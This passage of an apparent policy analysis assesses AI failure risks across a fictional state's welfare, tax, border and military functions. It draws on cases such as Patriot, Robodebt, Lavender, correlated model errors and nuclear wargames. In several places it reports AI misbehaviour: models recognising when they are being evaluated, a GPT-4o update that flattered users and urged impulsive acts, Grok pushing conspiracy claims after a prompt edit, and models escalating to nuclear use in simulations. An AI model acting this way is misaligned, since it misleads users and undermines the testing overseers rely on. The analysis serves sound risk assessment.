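Narrow systems are easier to test, but some have failed badly. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, one Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles on 22 March 2003 when its radar display identified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The missile appeared to be coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer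 automatically, got no reply and fired, in line with their rules of engagement.

The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had several causes, including the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, weak rules of engagement and the wide criteria that Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, explains that these criteria covered missiles from around the world. The software applied criteria that people had written in advance, not ones it had learned from data. In the other shootdown, Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

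This failure rate looks much worse per engagement than per flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. A rate of 1 in 10,000 flights, which sounds safe, would have meant four shootdowns on average.

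The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) points out that 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. It also found that the system suited a different war. Patriot ran mostly automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles among those 41,000 friendly flights. Patriot engaged all nine, and none did any damage, but nobody had properly adapted the system to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

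According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and the information never reached operator training. *Machine Failing* (2024) also argues that software choices made by procurement officials and contractors during development were central to the shootdowns, though it doesn't deny that operators made mistakes. Norland's narrow classifier could fail in the same way if Norland tested it mainly against missile raids.

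### Three welfare systems

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including while she was on benefits, so she appeared to have hidden income. People in her position then had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

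Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully raised about A$1.7 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. Robodebt used no learned model, and its arithmetic did what officials had asked for. Its results would have passed a test against the specification, so testers needed to compare them with the law, which based benefits on income in each fortnight.

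MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, also followed written rules. It compared records from claimants and employers and treated some mismatches as possible fraud. It then sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and not answering could lead to a finding of fraud, with penalties of up to four times the money involved. The state reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and found that 85% were wrong, Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. At that rate, an official who checked three cases would almost certainly have found a mistake.

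In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that these officials weren't told why an application's score was high. The authority also applied the law so harshly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

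The number of victims doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate, because the authority also accused many parents through investigations that didn't depend on the scores. But the Dutch model was learned from data, and officials couldn't see how it had produced a risk score. Robodebt and MiDAS didn't have this problem, because a lawyer could read the averaging rule and see what was wrong with it.

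### Lavender

The best-known military case of a learned model is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. They also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

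The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the system or the sample, so the 10% error rate depends on anonymous testimony, though the six officers had direct experience of the work.

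Khlaaf and Myers West add that errors build up when one AI tool feeds another. One model may mistranslate an intercepted call that another system then uses to identify a target. They also describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were near a target by counting mobile phones, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. If three such steps were right 95%, 90% and 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right in 77% of cases. Norland should therefore measure errors in target recommendation from the raw intelligence to the final ranking, because the whole process can perform poorly even when each part scores well.

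### What tests of general models show

A general-purpose model could avoid some of these mistakes. It can read a claimant's letter saying that she lost her job in June, the kind of detail that Robodebt's averaging ignored. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) suggests that models trained on both text and images could help weapons interpret a whole scene, including whether the people in it are civilians or wounded soldiers. It also warns that generative AI often produces false answers, and that there are no robust methods for estimating how often.

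OpenAI's figures show how much the rate can vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by its researchers in September 2025, argues that models invent facts partly because developers' tests reward a lucky guess more than "I don't know". On a test of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave wrong answers 75% of the time and almost never declined to answer. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, gave nearly the same share of right answers, but it declined about half the questions and got 26% wrong. These rates don't carry over to welfare claims, which are mostly easier. Norland's testers should still count wrong answers separately from refusals, because a caseworker can take over a claim the model declines but may never hear about one it gets wrong.

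In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to an Australian government department on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report, which Deloitte had prepared partly with GPT-4o, cited publications that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. An academic noticed the errors after the department had published the report.

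Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct itself, it will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 61% of the time. In November 2025, the research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time at tasks that take 27 minutes. Most of the tasks involved software. Newer models manage longer tasks, but a state would want a success rate far above 80% before letting a system stop people's benefits.

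Nobody knows how short tasks would have to be for an AI system to complete them with 99% reliability. If METR's curve kept its shape at that level, the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about seven seconds. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed, the limit would be about four minutes. METR can't determine the limit from its tests, because a few faulty tasks distort the result at such high success rates. Norland should measure its own tasks at the reliability it needs and ignore estimates extrapolated this far.

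Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before deployment less reliable.

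This weakens the 3/*n* rule, which assumes that the trials represent real use. If a model is more careful during tests, 30,000 clean trials may be a poor guide to how it will behave in the welfare office. A radar classifier that receives only tracks has much less information for telling a test from real use, though it can still fail on unfamiliar tracks. Staff could test a general model on copies of real cases as they arrive, while making the actual decisions themselves and comparing the results. This would work quite well for welfare but less well for air defence, because peacetime traffic gives little idea of how the model would act in a war. The general models in the WARBENCH tests made much worse decisions when they lost part of their information.

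### Why human review can fail

In principle, a person who checks the output can catch many errors. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes, one mistake gets through in every 1,000 cases. To reduce that to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to catch 99%. Officials often assume a rate that high without measuring it.

Michigan's figures suggest that it can be far lower. The state also reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which staff had taken some part and found that 44% were wrong, a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. MiDAS alone did much worse, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

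People who supervise a machine tend to accept what it recommends and stop looking for evidence against it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Hawley found it among the Patriot crews, but he warned against blaming them too much, because the Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had also put inexperienced people in important positions and trained them on routine drills.

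Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment on the problem for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants made a first choice, then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI system, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

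People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, though this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Harder tasks and a confident description of the adviser also affected how readily people changed their answers. A short introductory course could therefore make Norland's officers worse at catching errors, if it teaches them just enough to trust the system. The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so trained officers might behave differently, but the example of the Patriot crews is a reason not to assume they would.

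Rare errors are also harder to catch because people more often miss things they seldom find. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for hidden objects, as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As a system makes fewer errors, its reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of them, and the combined error rate would then fall more slowly than the system's own.

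Norland can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by slipping cases with known errors into their normal work. If caseworkers find 270 of 300, their catch rate is about 90%, give or take three or four percentage points. In air defence, officers should practise on simulated raids in which some of the tracks marked hostile are friendly aircraft. They also need enough time and separate information, because an officer who sees only the label "missile" has nothing to check it against.

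### Whether human error should set the standard

Khlaaf and Myers West use safety engineering to argue against general models in weapons. Engineers approve a system for a particular use, and they judge it against a limit on harm that society has already accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. A high score on a broad set of puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model is fit to choose targets. Training a model for everything also multiplies the ways it can fail, and war keeps producing situations that its training data didn't cover.

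Supporters of military AI often reply that people make terrible mistakes too, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the incident. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s by mistake. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, but Reuters couldn't confirm this. All six crew members survived.

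These cases show that human control isn't safe by itself, but they don't show that a general model would do better. Equipment also failed in the Navy case, so it isn't purely an example of human error. A fair comparison would give people and the model the same tracks, information and time to decide.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard. They argue that AI fails in different and unpredictable ways, and that safety means preventing harm, whoever did the job before. This goes a little too far. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of claims and a well-tested system wrongly refuses 0.5%, requiring 0.01% before switching would leave more people without money they are owed. But their objection is strong where errors are irreversible and test results may not hold in real conditions. A model that outperforms people in a simulator could still fail at the start of a war,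 in a way no officer would expect.

Norland can use both standards. A system should replace staff only if it does the job at least as well as they do. For functions that can kill, its errors should also stay within a fixed limit under the conditions where it will operate. The welfare ministry can test a system against both standards using the claims its panel has rechecked. Air defence has no comparable set of wartime cases with known answers. Until it has one, Norland has good reason to keep a narrow classifier there, with officers who have practised overruling it.

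## Estimating failures that strike several functions at once

Norland can't use six separate error rates to work out how often several functions will fail in the same week. This matters because offices can help each other only if some of them are still working. The ministry can borrow clerks from the tax office if only the welfare system stops, but not if welfare, tax and border control all stop on the same morning, because every office then needs its own clerks.

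In a *common-cause failure*, several functions fail together because they share a component, an update or a flaw. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, cites a definition that excludes cascades, in which one failure sets off the next. The false fraud flag that spread from welfare to tax audits and border control was a cascade. An update that made the model misread dates in all three offices would be a common cause. Separate databases would stop the flag from spreading but wouldn't protect the offices from the faulty update.

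### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Engineers often estimate such failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In this model, a share β of each component's failure probability *p* comes from a cause that hits the whole group at once, and the rest comes from causes that hit only that component. The chance that the shared cause strikes is therefore β × *p*.

Suppose each of Norland's six functions has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail in the same year is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. If β is 0.1, the shared cause alone has a 0.1% chance of bringing down all six in a given year. If β is 0.5, that chance is 0.5%.

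| β | All six fail | Years with no failure at all | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | once in a trillion years | 94.1% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | once in 1,000 years | 94.6% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | once in 200 years | 96.6% | 0.06 |
| 1 (everything shared) | once in 100 years | 99.0% | 0.06 |

The expected number of failures stays at 0.06 a year because each function still has a 1% chance of failing, whatever the cause. Sharing mainly affects the worst case. It also makes years without a failure more common, so a good record is weak evidence that a shared system is safe. A system that shares everything has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without a failure, compared with about 55% for six independent systems.

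The harm depends on how much worse a joint failure is than six separate ones. Suppose losing one function does one unit of harm. If losing all six did six units, expected harm would be 0.06 units a year at every value of β. But if no office can help another, losing all six might do 60 units, and expected harm rises to about 0.33 units a year when β is 0.5. To bring it back to 0.06 at that β, each function would have to fail about five and a half times less often than an independent one.

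The trillion-year figure is also unreliable. If β were only 0.001, all six functions would fail together about once in 100,000 years, ten million times as often. Six government systems in one country will almost certainly share at least that fraction of their failures, if only because they depend on the same power grid.

### Choosing a value for β

The values of β in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured β for one AI model that serves several functions of a state. Engineers who lack data often estimate β with a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe one from the international safety standard IEC 61508, with 37 questions about matters such as separation, staff training and testing. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 10%, depending partly on the type of equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen also report criticism that some questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem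 somewhat arbitrary.

β can be much higher for software, because every copy of a program contains the same defects. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, studied digital control systems for nuclear plants. The hardware method they started from allows a β of up to about 0.3. They widened the range for software to between 0.001 and 0.999. Experts still have to supply the scores, since there is little data on software that failed together.

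A defect does nothing until some input triggers it, so even identical copies don't always fail together. If Norland's model misreads handwritten dates, it will make errors in welfare and border control but not in air defence, because radar tracks contain no handwriting. A total outage of the shared model would stop all six jobs. The right β for one model doing six jobs is therefore below 1 for many flaws and close to 1 for an outage.

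Data from nuclear power also suggest that separation helps. A risk-assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021. Only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The NRC therefore tells analysts to cut the usual estimates to a tenth for failures across units. Norland's six narrow systems are more like separate reactor units than like two identical pumps in one cooling system, so a low β for them is reasonable.

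But the handbook warns that the NRC's standard models leave out failures with a common cause across different systems within a unit, so they underestimate the risk. In 1998 the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. The plant had two kinds of pump so that one problem wouldn't disable both, yet the pumps shared a minor part. Norland could have the same problem if its six contractors all build on one free software library.

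The beta-factor model also allows for only two outcomes, one function failing or all of them. Norland's auditors can do better by listing the shared causes they know about and counting how many functions each could hit. They would then need β only for the causes they haven't thought of.

| Shared cause | Separate narrow systems | One general system | One model in separate deployments | Several suppliers |
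|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to one model or program | 1 | 6 | 6, if all offices update together | up to 2 |
| False entry in the AI's memory | 1 | up to 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Error in the population register | 3 | 3 or more | 3 | 3 |

The last row is almost the same for every design, because welfare, tax and border control all need the same register of citizens, even if Norland buys six systems.

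### Programs written separately

Norland could back up its radar classifier by asking a second team to write another program for the same job. Safety engineers have hoped since the 1970s that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this on a small air-defence problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

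The 27 finished programs then ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255, eight programs failed together.

The programmers made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Students at both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain the pattern. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

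Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one small program and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained of inaccurate statements about their work. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion cases would take three billion trials without a joint failure.

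These results apply more to backups than to Norland's six functions. The students' programs all did the same job on the same inputs. A radar classifier and a benefits system don't, so a difficult radar track can't cause errors in the benefits system. Separate narrow systems should therefore fail more independently than the students' programs did.

AI could reduce that advantage. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, which has revived interest in the method. But if one language model writes the radar classifier and its backup, it may well make the same mistake in both.

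### Whether different language models err together

Developer A's model and developer B's model may make the same mistakes, even if Norland uses both. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set, each question had three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they chose the same one 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

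Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them. A government will mostly be choosing among accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

None of these percentages is a β, because the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while β concerns how often the second model fails when the first does. Random choice is also a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern among the best models, since two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

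Other tests, on work closer to a government's, also show models making the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is most relevant to welfare, where the AI has to apply statutes. In that study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Adding weaker models can lower a vote's accuracy in any case, but here the models also failed together too often to correct each other.

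However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Norland's welfare ministry could therefore send a claim to a caseworker whenever its models disagree. Fifteen models of uneven quality might disagree on most claims, so two or three good models would be more practical.

The nearest evidence for intelligence work comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the people answered different questions and a surprising event makes everyone wrong at once. Still, a Norland commander who asks three models whether the neighbour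 will attack shouldn't treat three matching answers as three independent opinions.

In the several-suppliers design, even a small overlap between the models' weaknesses makes it much more likely that all four functions fail together. Suppose β is 0.5 for each pair of functions that shares a model. The chance that a flaw in one model disables both of its functions is then 0.5% a year. If the two developers' models fail independently, all four functions will fail this way in the same year about once in 40,000 years. But if 5% of each function's failures come from a weakness that both models have, all four will fail together about once in 2,000 years.

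### One algorithm making many decisions

Shared algorithms can also make decisions worse when nothing has broken. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use *monoculture* to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. They analysed two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately than either firm does. They proved that both firms can have good reason to use the algorithm even though they would hire better people overall if neither did.

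An example from Norland's tax office shows how this can happen. Two inspectors each choose one of three tax returns to inspect, and one of the three is fraudulent. Each inspector's own ranking puts the fraudulent return first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An algorithm puts it first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. If both inspectors use the algorithm, they take its top two returns and catch the fraud 85% of the time.

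If the inspectors use their own judgement, the first catches the fraudulent return 60% of the time. When he misses it, the second picks it from the two remaining returns 70% of the time. Together they catch it in 88% of cases, although each alone is less accurate than the algorithm. If both rely on the algorithm, the second inspector adds no new judgement about the return that the first one overlooked.

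This loss arises only where several officials choose from the same pool, which isn't the case for most of Norland's functions. It can also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the total loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But a small total loss can still fall heavily on the few people whom the algorithm misjudges every time.

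*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for people who were rejected for every position they applied to. It used records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, held by pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position used their play to decide whether to recommend them. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. The algorithms rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, only about 3% of these people would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

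The researchers also examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the types of job, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a shared vendor. The researchers also measured repeated rejection, not whether those rejections were mistakes, so some pymetrics applicants may have suited none of the jobs they applied for.

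When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. In a simulation of wider but still realistic job searches, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the risk that all would be rejected below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

Much of this similarity probably came from shared data. Applicants couldn't replay the games for 330 days, and pymetrics reused their old results for every new application in that time. But a shared model can repeat an error even when no data is shared. Suppose Norland's model tends to treat one way of spelling foreign names as a sign of a false identity. Even if each office has a separate deployment and no fraud flag passes between them, the welfare ministry, the tax office and the border guards could each wrongly suspect the same man. Their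 three warnings would appear independent and so look like strong evidence against him. He also has no other state to turn to, whereas a rejected job applicant can at least look for an employer that uses another vendor.

### One change reaching every user

A single developer can quickly change a model for everyone who uses it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

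An update like this would do different damage in each of Norland's functions. The model might tell a commander that his favourite target is the best one, approve whatever amount of fuel a supply officer suggests, and agree with a border guard's hunch about a traveller. None of these would look like a system failure, so each office might notice a few odd decisions and blame its own staff. It could take weeks for anyone to connect them.

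The change wasn't unusual, either. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's custom version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. But a government that runs its own fixed copy of a model wouldn't automatically receive changes made for the public chatbot.

A change to a model's standing instructions (its *system prompt*) can spread just as fast. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) cites its reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

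xAI called the change unauthorised and said that someone had got around its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). In July, Grok praised itself as "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt, as described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). An edit of a few lines can therefore be a common cause for every function that uses the same prompt. Norland could limit this by giving each office its own prompt and requiring two people to approve any change, but the second measure works only if nobody can bypass it.

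### The costs of keeping systems apart

The same reach lets a good correction spread quickly. OpenAI could start withdrawing its update for all users at once, and xAI could undo a harmful instruction by changing one prompt. If Norland's parliament changes the legal definition of a household, a single team can update the rule in a general system for every function that uses it. With separate systems, the welfare, tax and border contractors each have to make the change, and a family may count as one household in one office and two in another until the last contractor finishes.

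Separate systems can also fail where they connect. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported thrust in imperial units and another's expected metric. Robodebt had a similar failure, since its averaging could produce wrong debts from the tax office's correct annual figures.

Knight and Leveson remarked that many faults in large systems lie in the connections between components, which was one reason they didn't extend their results beyond small programs. They hadn't measured this, but it could matter for Norland. If Norland links only five of the 15 possible pairs among its six systems, and each link has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, it should expect 0.05 link failures a year on top of the 0.06 failures in the functions themselves. Separation would then nearly double the average number of failures while making a total collapse much less likely.

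Separate records can also hide contradictions, as when the tax office knows about a claimant's new job and the welfare ministry doesn't. A general system that reads both files could find the contradiction immediately. But it could also resolve the contradiction wrongly and copy the error into both files, so officials would need it to report contradictions to a person before changing anything.

Six different systems are also harder to maintain. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different kinds of equipment for the same task because the extra complexity gives staff more chances to make mistakes. Norland would need people who understand each of the six systems, and a small country may struggle to find them.

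Staggered updates would keep some of the advantages of a single model. With separate deployments, Norland could install a new version first in the tax office, where a badly chosen audit does little harm, and last in air defence. Offices that share one copy of the model can't do this. If the offices update one week apart, a fault may show up before the new version reaches the interceptors, but a needed repair also reaches them five weeks late. For an ordinary improvement, the delay matters very little. If the update corrects how the model recognises friendly aircraft, air defence should get it as soon as its own tests are finished.

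## Judging the effect on escalation and on rival states

The failures described so far cause harm inside Norland. But Norland also has a hostile neighbour, which will react to what the AI does in a crisis and may react to Norland simply having it. An assessor should judge these two reactions separately, because a system could act cautiously in every crisis and still frighten a neighbour that can't see how it works.

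### How language models behave in wargames

No government is known to have let a general model manage a real crisis, so the evidence comes from wargames, in which players respond to an invented conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early experiment in which one language model played all eight invented countries. They repeated it with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each game lasted 14 turns, and on each turn a country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each game started in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

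All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the game began in peace. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They are now several generations old, and the researchers warned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results. The game also had no human players, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

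In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which small Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president over two rounds. By the second round, a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up.

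The teams and models could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less aggressive in others. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

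One result suggests that instructions are an unreliable way to control a model. The president's orders were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. When given these orders, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o held fire less often. Perhaps the models gave most weight to the first two orders, which both concern protecting American forces.

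The models also wrote discussions between the six members of each simulated team, but these were of poor quality and had, in the researchers' words, a "farcical harmony". Making every player a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the results. A Norland minister who asks one model to play six advisers will therefore probably get the same opinion from all of them.

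### The simulated nuclear crises of 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

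At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 threats or uses of nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of its games against other models. When it faced a deadline, it used at least tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and 21 games are too few for precise rates. Still, a model that looks restrained in an open-ended test may not stay restrained in a real crisis, where officers often need an answer by a deadline.

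The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede, so the lack of concessions is weaker evidence of how the models would advise a real government than it first seems.

### Newer tests and unstable answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, puts less pressure on the models to win. It uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models each answered every question five times by choosing from a fixed list of responses, which produced about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at CSIS and at the military supplier Scale AI.

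In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threats were much more common. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often changed their answers when they were given the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek this figure was 42%. If a commander asks such a model once, the advice may depend partly on chance. A model can also be consistent without being restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

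The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias. They also had no human answers for comparison. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 19% of escalation answers, so the fixed list sometimes left out what a model would have recommended.

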